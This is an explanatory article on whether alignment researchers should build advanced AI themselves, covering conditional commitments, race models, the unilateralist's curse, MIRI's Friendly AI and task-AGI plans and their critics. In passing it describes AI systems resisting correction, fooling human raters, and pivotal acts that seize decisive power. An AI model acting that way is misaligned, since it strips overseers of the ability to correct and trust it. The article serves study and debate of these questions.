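# Would alignment researchers build advanced AI themselves, and under what conditions?

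## The question and the reasoning behind it

Alignment research is the study of how to make an AI system pursue what its makers intended, including in situations its training did not cover. The field grew largely out of worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them at nearly all of it. A system that capable with the wrong aims might resist correction, and many alignment researchers think human extinction is a possible result.

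Some alignment researchers have set out to build advanced AI themselves. In the early 2000s the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit, planned to create a "Friendly AI", its name for a superintelligence with good effects on humanity. Others in the field have since founded or joined companies that compete to build the strongest models. They usually attach conditions. A developer may promise to build only what it can show to be safe, or to stop if a more careful project gets ahead. Such a promise is a conditional commitment, and the condition that should activate it is its trigger. The promise's value depends largely on who decides whether the trigger has occurred, and on how much the developer would then have to give up to keep it.

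### Why people who fear the technology build it

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent almost seven years studying catastrophic risks from AI at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He put the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and he thought no developer, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The most promising plan he could describe was to get lucky, or else to have weaker AI systems do the missing research very quickly, under commercial and geopolitical pressure. He did not think the medical and economic benefits justified that risk, given what was known at the time. The only justification he still considered viable was "the possibility that someone else will develop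 it anyways instead".

If someone else will build advanced AI anyway, a careful group that stays out does not reduce the danger and gives up whatever influence it might have had. Carlsmith thought this influence was considerable. A company at the frontier can do alignment research on the strongest models and publish the results, and it can support regulation with evidence that outsiders lack. He judged that these benefits outweighed Anthropic's part in speeding up the race, though he was less sure of this than he wished to be. He also distrusted any story in which the company does good even though it cripples its own business. That reservation is serious because a company's promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive.

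Carlsmith also gave a bad argument of the same form, in which someone reasons that other people will build advanced AI anyway and that they want to be part of the action. An observer will find it hard to tell this motive from the respectable one, since people with either motive act the same way until they have to honor a condition they set for building it.

### What "aligned" means

A promise to build only aligned AI depends on what "aligned" means. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI as aligned, or more precisely intent-aligned, if it is trying to do what you want it to do. This definition covers the AI's motives but not its skill, so an intent-aligned assistant can still misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build a misaligned successor while trying to build an aligned one. A team that built only intent-aligned systems could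 therefore still cause a disaster.

A value-aligned system acts on good values of its own. Suppose a president who has lost an election orders an AI system to find a way to keep him in office. A system that is only intent-aligned with the president looks for one, while a value-aligned system refuses, as a decent official would. The intent-aligned system is only as safe as the person giving the orders. With a value-aligned system, the makers have the difficult task of getting the values right when they may not have many chances to correct them.

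Researchers disagree about whether to aim for value alignment or intent alignment. Seth Herd, in a post on the forum LessWrong, considers it close to impossible to value-align an AGI in the near term and wants intent alignment to get more attention. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that intent alignment alone would not lower existential risk ("x-risk") far enough and could even raise it, so developers should aim for values that a society has settled democratically. The dispute affects what a developer has to prove, because tests showing that a model reliably obeys its operators will reassure Herd more than someone who fears the operators.

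### Four forms of condition

The most direct condition is to build once the team is confident enough that the system is aligned. This doesn't specify how confident the team must be. A 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable in a bridge, but a group that expects its rivals to take a 50% risk may consider 10% responsible. Unless the team hands the decision to someone else, it also judges its own work, when years of effort and a great deal of money depend on the answer being yes.

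A group may instead say that it will build advanced AI only if others will build it anyway. This condition depends on a forecast of other people's behaviour, and in a field with several competitors, each group can nearly always support that forecast by pointing to the others. All of them may even be right, since each group's work is evidence for the others' forecasts.

A developer can also promise to stop and help a better project. The best-known example is in OpenAI's Charter, which commits the company to assist a "value-aligned" project that is close to AGI. (Here "value-aligned" means that the project has the right aims, not that its AI has good values.) The promise takes effect only if the developer admits that a competitor is both ahead and at least as trustworthy. If two leading teams each believe they are the more careful one, neither will stop to help the other.

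The most demanding condition is to build only with everyone's consent. The argument for it is that it would be unfair to impose the risk on people who had no part in the decision. Carlsmith accepts much of this and holds that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living human. But nobody can ask everyone, so a treaty, a legislature or a vote would have to stand in for universal consent. Taken strictly, the condition would also let any one person block a system that might have done great good.

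Developers can hold several of these conditions at once, which tends to weaken the strictest one. For example, a team that believes others will build advanced AI anyway has a reason to build with less confidence in its own system than it would otherwise require.

### An illustrative comparison

A small calculation shows how the choice depends on the alternatives. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a good outcome has probability 0.6 if the team builds and 0.3 if it abstains and others build instead. Suppose further that the probability is 0.9 if a coordinated pause succeeds, that is, a halt or slowdown that binds all leading developers. Let *c* be the probability of a successful pause if the team abstains. Abstaining is then worth

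0.9*c* + 0.3(1 − *c*) = 0.3 + 0.6*c*,

and building is worth 0.6. The two are equal at *c* = 0.5. If the team thinks a pause less likely than that, it should build, although by its own estimate it has a 40% chance of a bad outcome. Two people can thus agree entirely about how dangerous the technology is and still part ways over whether to build it, because they disagree about *c*.

Public statements give some idea of *c*, but no number. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also preferred a slower pace but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In July 2026, staff of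 several AI companies signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for "pacing" development. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they did not want a pause. The episode suggests that *c* is low for now and that people inside the industry think they can raise it.

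The comparison leaves out a lot, starting with the fact that the 0.6 is the team's own estimate. If the true figure is 0.45, the break-even point falls to *c* = 0.25, and a team that puts the chance of a pause at 0.4 builds when it should have abstained. People with gloomier estimates also tended not to found AI companies, so the founders are not a random sample of those who have thought about the question.

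Second, the 0.6 has to describe what happens if the team joins the race, which it may lose. If a less careful rival has an even chance of finishing first anyway, joining is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3, which is again 0.45.

Third, building can itself lower *c*, because every new competitor gives the existing ones a reason to hurry and makes an agreement harder to negotiate. If there are four similar teams, *c* might be 0.4 when one abstains alone and 0.7 when all four abstain. Abstaining alone is then worth 0.54 and building is worth 0.6, so each team builds. If all four had abstained, the value would have been 0.72. Each team calculates correctly, but the group ends up with a worse result. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term that Transformer applied to the executives in Davos.

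Carlsmith answers that some actors in the race have made clear they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, and that one company's restraint won't change their minds. He also points out that a frontier company can work for restraint from within, for instance by sharing credible evidence of danger, in which case building might raise *c*. Both are factual claims that could be true, but a developer's self-interest makes them easy to believe.

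### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every team is honest and cares only about the common good, having several teams creates a problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derive it from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. In their version, any one of several agents can undertake an initiative that affects everybody, so the most optimistic agent in effect makes the decision.

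In the model, each of *N* agents estimates the initiative's true value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the initiative is actually harmful and each agent has a probability *p* of misjudging it as good, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If five AI teams each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging their system ready, the probability that at least one launches is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%. If three of the five must agree before anyone may launch, the probability of a launch drops to 0.9%.

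These figures assume that one team's mistake does not make another's more likely. But AI developers hire from the same pool, read the same papers and use similar tests, so their mistakes will often coincide. In the extreme case, all five teams rely on the same flawed evaluation and go wrong together. The chance of at least one wrongful launch is then only 10%, but it is also 10% under majority rule. Shared errors therefore make the curse milder but also remove most of the benefit of voting.

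Bostrom and colleagues also discuss remedies other than the vote. Agents can pool their evidence, though they often still disagree afterward. They can also correct for the curse on their own, by asking what the initiative is worth assuming everyone else has judged it a bad idea. The size of the correction depends on the group. In the paper's example, the true values and the errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an agent should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two agents, and above 1 if there are four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another LessWrong post, argues that rational agents can correct for the curse in this way, contrary to the common impression that it affects agents of every kind. A founder who reasons this way would treat the refusal of equally informed colleagues to build as evidence against his own optimism.

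The paper suggests, as the simplest rule, a vote among everyone able to undertake the initiative. It notes that this group may favor going ahead, because people who thought the initiative a mistake may never have acquired the means to carry it out. In AI, for example, a vote among frontier developers would leave out everyone who decided against becoming one.

The curse also works in reverse when an initiative needs everyone's agreement, because the most pessimistic member then decides. If five developers must all join a pause that would be good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause has a 41% chance of failing. A rule that nobody may build without unanimous consent has the same weakness. It protects well against a reckless launch, but one mistaken veto can block a project that should go ahead.

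Critics object that history favours people who acted alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises a concession by Bostrom and colleagues in the original paper that past experience does not clearly support their principle. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, would probably have lost a vote among colleagues with the same security clearance on whether to leak the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues reply that lucky acts of defiance may be easier to remember than unlucky ones, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential to authority that a push towards unilateral action did them good. The historical argument is also harder to apply to superintelligence, because the record consists of initiatives whose failures people survived, and the fear is that a single AI failure might leave no survivors.

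### A race among builders

The curse arises among agents who share a goal and misjudge the facts. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies nearly the opposite case, in which teams know exactly how much risk they are taking and take it because they want to win.

Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when *μ* is high, but a team can get ahead by dropping precautions when *μ* is low. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who succeeds,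 while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The paper then solves for the Nash equilibrium, the state in which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it also adds a risk of disaster of *ε*/*n*, from the races it would have won anyway. The gain and the risk balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety.

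The paper also solves the case in which each team knows its own capability and the case in which every team knows everyone's. For *μ* = 2, its formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

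The effect of information in the model surprised its authors. Ignorance is always the safest state. If a leading team knows that a rival is close behind, it has an added reason to cut precautions. Whether open or private knowledge is more dangerous depends on the circumstances. Open knowledge can be safer when enmity is low and precautions slow a team down a lot.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it makes the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many competitors. Otherwise the authors recommend having fewer teams and reducing hostility between them, through mergers, joint projects and shared aims. They add that secrecy about capabilities, which makes the race safer in the model, can hinder the trust that such agreements need.

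A safety-minded group that enters the race could make disaster more likely. In the model, with *μ* = 2, full enmity and no information, a fifth team raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 60%. The group's good intentions do not help if it is convinced that nobody else's success would be acceptable, since that conviction is enmity in the model.

How far this result applies to real teams depends on the model's assumptions. All the teams are equally hostile to one another and draw their capabilities from the same range, and the first AI built decides the outcome permanently. No team can stay out of the race or negotiate a pause, although the paper mentions agreements as a way to escape the equilibrium. The model also excludes any team that keeps full precautions whatever its rivals do. Such a team would be safe whenever it won, but it would win less often against rivals who cut corners,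 and most arguments for a careful builder depend on its staying near the front.

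## The Singularity Institute's plan to build a Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute started work in 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder and main theorist, had believed as a teenager that a powerful enough self-improving machine would become benevolent on its own, so the only task was to build one soon. He dropped that belief at about twenty. For about the next decade, he assumed that a superintelligence would be a disaster unless its designers took great care over its goals. He usually spoke of his own institute, or a group very much like it, as the designer.

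A short article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), introduced the institute's theory of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky's book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) then described a goal architecture that would make an AI benevolent. He focused on how the goals should be structured and left their content largely open.

The institute wanted to settle the AI's goals in advance because it expected no second chance. Muehlhauser and Helm, two of its staff, explained that an AI that improves itself could become too powerful for anyone to stop, so its goals have to match people's before then. Yudkowsky also argued, in the 2008 paper *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, that a small group might have to do the work. He thought plans requiring everybody's cooperation were unworkable and those requiring a majority took decades, while a single group with enough talent and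 money could act without waiting for either.

### What the AI would compute

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed what a Friendly AI should do. He considered deciding this easier than the technical problem of giving an AI any goal that would not kill everyone by accident. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

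The proposal depends on a distinction between a person's decision and the person's "volition". If Fred wants a diamond and decides to ask for box A, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act on the volition of humanity as a whole.

The AI would first model every living person in enough detail to predict how their wishes would change if they knew more, thought more and were closer to the person they would like to be. For someone called Fred, this would approximate giving him the facts he lacks, letting him think for a year and asking his opinion after he had matured for fifty years. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI would disregard his wish to kill. The AI would also predict how people would influence one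 another, since nobody's opinions develop in isolation.

The AI would then estimate how far to trust each prediction. Yudkowsky used "spread" for how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is, "muddle" for how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain to the person's present self.

Next, the AI would look for wishes that many people's volitions share. A strong and clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose humanity's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the existing supply. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI would leave the question open and call a programmer,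 or shut itself down.

Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that would mainly work out what humanity would want to replace it with. The replacement might be a different AI, a constitution or nothing at all. He therefore thought that the programmers did not have to get everything right the first time. Two days after drafting the essay, he made the rules for combining people's wishes optional, and he warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. Writers in the field later called this kind of system a sovereign AI, because it acts in the world on its own judgement of what is good.

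Yudkowsky included all of humanity in the extrapolation because he thought that programmers had no special right to decide for everyone else. He tested the idea by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a mistake. Neither side would accept the other's values, but both might agree to extrapolate the wishes of the whole species. However, nobody can guarantee a decent result. If 80% of people remained selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, which Yudkowsky called "a real possibility". He still refused to add a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong.

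### The conditions for switching it on

Yudkowsky's main condition for setting the AI irrevocably in motion was first verifying that it was significantly better than the programmers at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. He expected the theory of Friendly AI, which was still unfinished, to specify the necessary tests.

The theory might also call for a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky was sure that even the best future would contain something that horrified people today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800, so a judge could veto a good outcome out of shock. A judge could also approve a bad outcome after reading a clever justification for it.

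The programmers could stop the project at any time before launch. Yudkowsky ruled out adjusting the system once it was running, because he regarded that as taking over the world. If the programmers found the predicted outcome unacceptable, they could try another definition of humanity's wishes, but he allowed them about three attempts before he would call them incompetent.

These conditions are stricter than those most later developers have set for themselves, but the team itself would have judged whether each was met. It would have written the theory, run the tests and appointed the Last Judge. The main test, which checks whether the AI is better than its programmers at spotting flaws, is also limited because the programmers can only plant the kinds of flaws they have already thought of.

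The institute never came close to launching a Friendly AI. In October 2013, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it was still formulating the problem. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said his next task was to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook.

### Karnofsky's objection to launching at all

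In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-directed, would not recommend the institute to donors. Part of his case concerned the institute's competence. For instance, it lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. But he also thought the plan to build a Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous even if the best team in the world carried it out.

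Karnofsky imagined a scenario in which the Singularity Institute has a formal argument that its AI is Friendly and considers the argument airtight, a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked it, and the institute switches the AI on. He put the chance at more than 90% that the outcome would be about as bad as one caused by an unfriendly AI.

He saw several ways for this to happen. The code might not capture the values the programmers intended, or it might capture them perfectly and the values might prove catastrophic. Even with good values, the AI might have a flawed model of the world, and the flaw might not show until the AI had greatly changed its surroundings. More generally, he believed that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

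Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90% figure, and Yudkowsky's plan allowed for some learning. The programmers could work on the initial dynamic for years, and the AI would shut down when its predictions became too uncertain. But all this testing would take place before the system was released into the world. Karnofsky's example of the flawed world model is a good one because such a model would pass these tests.

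Karnofsky's alternative was "tool AI". An agent works out which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but shows the result to a person, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route that the driver can ignore. He thought that most software already worked this way and that a very intelligent tool would be much safer than an agent. It could also help people solve the problem of Friendliness and test a proposed set of goals before anyone gave them to an agent. Since the institute encouraged people to build agents, he concluded that its work would raise the risk of extinction if it had any effect.

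Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, said that Karnofsky's complaints were mostly either correct or wrong in ways the institute had never clearly explained. He put the point about tool AI in the second group. He also argued that the objection to launching a Friendly AI depended on the case for tool AI. If no safer route exists, a high risk of failure does not by itself show that the institute should leave the job to someone else.

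Yudkowsky's reply focused on the tool, which he thought sounded much safer in plain English than it was. Suppose that a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Its users cannot check how the protein will fold, so they have to trust the prediction. Asking for plans that people will understand and believe creates other problems. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost, as the tool predicted. Yudkowsky concluded that a safe tool would need much the same specialists as a safe agent. He did not rule tools out, but he denied that they were such an obvious solution that the institute had been negligent in not discussing them.

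Yudkowsky was right that putting a person between the plan and the action does not make the plan safe. It has also since proved easy to turn a tool into an agent. Developers first sold language models as systems that answer questions, then connected the same kind of model to software that lets it act. Karnofsky had foreseen that someone might do this to gain power, and he wanted security measures to prevent it. But Yudkowsky's reply left Karnofsky's original objection largely intact. If tools are nearly as hard to make safe as agents, people should worry more about tools, but they have no more reason to trust a Friendly AI that a hundred experts have approved.

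### Wei Dai's case against the plan

MIRI abandoned the plan mainly because alignment turned out to be harder than it had hoped. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) argues that the plan was bad from the start, and would have been even if alignment had been easy. Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, had criticised it since 2004.

People who knew MIRI disagree about how far it intended to build the system itself. One commenter, who had been around its researchers for about a decade, remembered its strategy as doing technical research, building up a field and improving the judgement of important decision-makers. After that discussion, Dai removed a phrase about taking over the world, and the commenter came to accept that there had been a real debate about simply going ahead and building. After the period that Dai criticises, MIRI became interested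 in a more limited "task AGI", which would carry out one decisive act and leave the rest to people.

Dai first objects that Yudkowsky was relying on his own metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Dai thinks Yudkowsky was too confident that he had solved it. He also objects to anyone solving philosophical problems against a deadline and building the answers into an AI while most professional philosophers reject them. A commenter asked why the majority's view should matter if academic philosophy is broken, but added that you don't show your own view is right by showing that others are wrong.

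Coherent extrapolated volition was partly an attempt to avoid this problem, since humanity's extrapolated wishes could correct the programmers' philosophy. But the procedure needs a definition of "volition" before it can start. Yudkowsky conceded in 2004 that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. A philosophical mistake at the start could therefore be permanent.

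Dai also objects that success would have given a small group the power to change or destroy the world. Yudkowsky's rule against adjusting a running system restrains the programmers only if they obey it. Just before the launch, they would have had a machine that could do almost anything, and outsiders would have had to trust what they said it was about to do.

Most people would not have agreed to the plan if they had known about it. Dai compares his objection to the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for scientific consensus and strong public support before anyone builds superintelligence. Hibbard made a similar complaint much earlier, in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). He thought the institute failed to recognise the importance of politics in making AI safe, and quoted its prediction that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable".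 Coherent extrapolated volition would have counted everyone's wishes only as the AI predicted them, and nobody would have had a chance to refuse.

Dai also argues that the plan encouraged competitors. Shane Legg learned of the idea of AGI from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000 and later co-founded DeepMind, which Yudkowsky introduced to the investor Peter Thiel. Dai believes the plan also helped inspire OpenAI and made it harder for advocates of a pause to get attention.

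This is the weakest of the five. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who took the other side in the thread, pointed out that trying to build a Friendly AI and talking loudly about superintelligence were separate decisions. The talk may well have sped up the race, but Dai himself had recommended in 2004 that the institute put more effort into publicising the dangers. Byrnes doubted that DeepMind's founders were trying to beat MIRI to anything, since they used very different methods and probably expected MIRI to fail. The known facts show that Yudkowsky helped some future competitors, but not that his plan to build an AI motivated them.

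### The launch dilemma

Dai's most important argument concerns what he calls illegible safety problems, which are flaws that the people in charge do not recognise or understand. He thinks a small team was unlikely to find all of them in time, and that even if none existed, the team could not have had good enough grounds to be sure. A cautious team would therefore never be confident enough to launch, which makes its plan pointless, and a team that launched anyway would be reckless.

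Dai's evidence comes from cryptography. A proof that an encryption scheme is secure depends on assumptions, for example about what an attacker can do. If a real attacker can do something else, such as measure how long the computer takes to respond, the scheme can fail even if the proof is mathematically correct. Dai notes that researchers have found such holes years after a "provably secure" scheme came into wide use, although its proof was public and many people had good reason to look for mistakes. Karnofsky had quoted an earlier version of this comparison in 2012. A Friendly AI would be harder to analyse than an encryption scheme, and far fewer people would have checked the work of a team that valued speed and secrecy.

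One commenter thought the argument proves too much, because experts can build encryption that deserves a good deal of trust even though many people wrongly believe their home-made encryption is secure. If a team really had a solution, had "triple quadruple checked everything" and had decided through a sane and moral process who would govern the result, the commenter would want it to go ahead.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what repeated checking can achieve. Suppose that a design has an even chance of being safe, and that the team's check passes every safe design but also 20% of unsafe ones. A design that passes is then safe with probability

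0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83%.

If three independent checks each miss 20% of unsafe designs, the probability that a design that passes all three is safe rises to 99%. If the same people repeat the same mistake in all three checks, it stays at 83%. The team also cannot measure its own error rate well, because it does not know which flaws it has missed. If a single check actually misses 80% of unsafe designs instead of 20%, the probability is only 56%.

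The dilemma holds if a responsible launch requires near certainty, because a small team cannot reach that by checking its own work. But it isn't obvious that the standard should be so high. In the previous section's comparison, a good outcome had only a 30% probability if the team abstained and others built instead, so even 56% is an improvement. Calling the launch "reckless" therefore assumes something about what would happen without it.

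The other half of the dilemma is also too hasty, because a team that never launches can still do useful research. Some people in the thread described MIRI's work that way. MIRI tried to solve the problem, found that it could not, and changed course without launching anything. But Dai thinks we were lucky that MIRI's ideas were nowhere near working. If they had nearly worked, he thinks, MIRI might have been tempted to launch, and would then have had a high chance of destroying the world.

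Dai said he would be more satisfied if thousands of first-rate researchers examined the design in public over years or decades, as cryptographers do when the American standards agency NIST chooses an encryption standard. He would still worry about problems that nobody had thought of, but he conceded that checking can sometimes justify a launch. MIRI could not have met this standard, because public scrutiny on that scale would have made it impossible to work secretly or quickly.

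### Whether any other plan was better

Byrnes described his defence of MIRI as roughly three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy. He did not deny that the plan had terrible features. He had already disputed the charge of inspiring rivals, and he argued that Dai's other objections apply to any project that builds superintelligence. Even a large international laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva, would have to rely on disputed philosophy. It would overlook safety problems, put a few people in reach of enormous power and endanger billions who had not agreed to it. If it waited for the world's consent, someone else would build the system first. Byrnes granted that such a laboratory might follow a fairer procedure, but he expected its outcome to be no better than that of MIRI in 2010, and probably much worse.

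This argument works well against someone who wants a different builder, but Dai wanted nobody to build superintelligence yet. He had proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more exceptionally intelligent people, and trying to delay AI until they were old enough to work on the problem. Byrnes replied that existing geniuses mostly don't work on AI safety and have probably done more to advance dangerous AI than to make AI safe. In his view, having more of them would speed up both kinds of research and lead to the same outcome sooner.

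That objection weakens Dai's proposal for using the extra time, but not his case for a delay. In his 2025 post he still favours pausing or slowing AI development, though he doubts that people are good enough at strategy to use the time well. Byrnes accepts that some delay is possible and worth seeking, but he expects someone to build superintelligence eventually anyway. The two disagree mostly about *c*, the previous section's term for the chance that a pause succeeds.

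The commenter who would trust a thoroughly checked solution took a position between them. This commenter thought nobody should build AGI, but that if someone will do so anyway, it might be right to build an aligned one first. Dai would not endorse even this rule, because people tend to see themselves as careful and everyone else as reckless.

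## MIRI's criteria for a project fit to build AGI

In the mid-2010s, MIRI stopped expecting the first AGI to work out what humanity wants and came to prefer a task AGI, which would carry out limited jobs its operators set. One of those jobs would have to be a "pivotal act", an action large enough to end the danger that someone else builds a catastrophic AI. Yudkowsky's usual example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI models. People could then take their time deciding what a sovereign AI should do.

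Nobody seems to know exactly when the change happened. In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, one commenter remembered an intentional switch around 2016 but wasn't sure of the year. Another posted an AI-generated chronology that traces the idea to June 2015, when Yudkowsky started an article about it on the reference site Arbital.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave the reasons in a public discussion in 2022. He expected a developer to have at most a few years between learning how to build AGI and seeing someone else destroy the world with it. He doubted anyone could get coherent extrapolated volition working in that time. He also thought a sovereign AI that was 95% right could cause far more suffering than a limited system that was 95% right. Yudkowsky added that a sovereign AI would have to learn what people want in situations far outside its training, and would have to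 learn it from human raters it could fool.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suspected that the sovereign might be easier than the task AGI. What an agent wants may have a short mathematical description, whereas the phrase "without undesirable side effects," in an instruction to put a strawberry on a plate, hides a great deal of complexity. Bensinger conceded that she might be right in theory but still thought it unrealistic to attempt a sovereign with the first AGI. Mitchell Porter, a commenter, objected that whoever controlled a task AGI would become a kind of world government and would be tempted to use it for other things. Bensinger agreed that the situation would be fragile but said it would at least give humanity the option of waiting.

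### The eight steps

MIRI published its reasoning in December 2017, in a fundraising post with a part called "strategic background". It started from a good outcome and repeatedly asked what would most likely have to happen first:

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be and brings it about.
2. Before that, it has a stable period in which to improve its judgement and solve the full alignment problem, because decisions made in a hurry could lock in terrible mistakes.
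3. For such a period to begin, the acute risk from AGI has to end.
4. Some new technology ends it.
5. Task-directed AGI systems develop this technology by automating a fairly small set of scientific and engineering jobs.
6. These systems are "minimal aligned AGI", with only the capabilities that the jobs require.
7. The developer is an "operationally adequate" project with a long enough lead to spend time on safety, and it understands how the system's parts solve problems and why they are safe together.
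8. Well before that, leading researchers steer the field towards designs that people can understand and align, since most other designs would take years to fix afterwards.

MIRI's own research was aimed at the last step. It did not believe that any existing project met the standard in step 7.

*Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* says that MIRI was "not trying to develop AGI", as some readers had thought, and that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. MIRI used "minimal aligned AGI" to mean that developers should do as much safety work as they can and also keep the system's capabilities to a minimum, because each extra capability is one more thing to align and one more way to fail. Some readers had misread the phrase as "minimally aligned AGI", as though developers should do the least possible safety work and then launch. A good design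 should still fail safely if the system turns out much smarter than its makers intended.

One reader asked about the borderline case of a team that knows of a flaw it cannot fix, expects the flaw to show only above a certain level of intelligence, and runs the system well below that level. The reply was that a team that relies heavily on this approach with its first AGI is probably in a really bad state. In a promising design, the system would never look for solutions to problems its operators don't want solved, whereas the reader's system would look for them and fail only because it lacked, say, enough hardware.

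### Whether MIRI meant to build it

After the correction, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, resumed the argument about MIRI's own intentions in the thread under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*.

Habryka, the commenter in the previous section who remembered MIRI as a research and field-building group, relied mainly on that memory. He read the Arbital articles on task AGI as public advice to whoever ended up building one. He also thought people wrongly equated a pivotal act with taking over the world, since an international ban on AI would count as one too. He saw an enormous difference between planning to take over the world and telling whoever will build AGI anyway, preferably a legitimate developer, what to do with it.

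Taylor cited private conversations at MIRI about possible pivotal acts, such as melting all GPUs, uploading human minds to computers or using nanotechnology. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, she was told the act had to be much bigger. MIRI also expected the first AGI to be so far ahead of its competitors that even a deliberately limited and inefficient version could carry out the act. Taylor pointed out that such a lead goes with a massive concentration of power. She did not claim that MIRI would certainly build the system itself, and said it was unclear how much leverage the organisation thought it had.

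Taylor's evidence shows that MIRI wanted someone to perform a pivotal act with an AGI, which Habryka hardly disputes, but it gives little indication of who. Habryka's memories are more relevant to that question, but he admitted that he understood MIRI's later years of confidential research much less well and could not rule out that MIRI planned to perform the act itself then. Dai guessed that people at MIRI had different intentions and that Yudkowsky, who had the most influence, was also the most eager to take part in building a world-altering AI.

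### The six dimensions

After Yudkowsky complained that there was no AGI project a researcher could join to serve the common good, an AI researcher asked him in November 2017 what a good one would look like. MIRI published his informal answer in May 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, after several failed attempts to revise it. He graded each dimension as "token", "improving" or "adequate", and in some cases "excellent". A good project has to be at least "adequate" on all six.

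The first dimension is trustworthy command, which requires everyone with authority over the AI, including every board member, to understand how difficult and dangerous alignment is. The board must not object if the technical leaders are prepared to erase the disks should the board suddenly decide to publish the AI. A project earns only an "improving" grade if a contract transfers control of the technology from the board to a group that understands alignment. It does not earn even a token grade if the people in power want an AGI in every household or expect any AGI to be friendly automatically. Yudkowsky attributed the second view to Google co-founder Larry Page.

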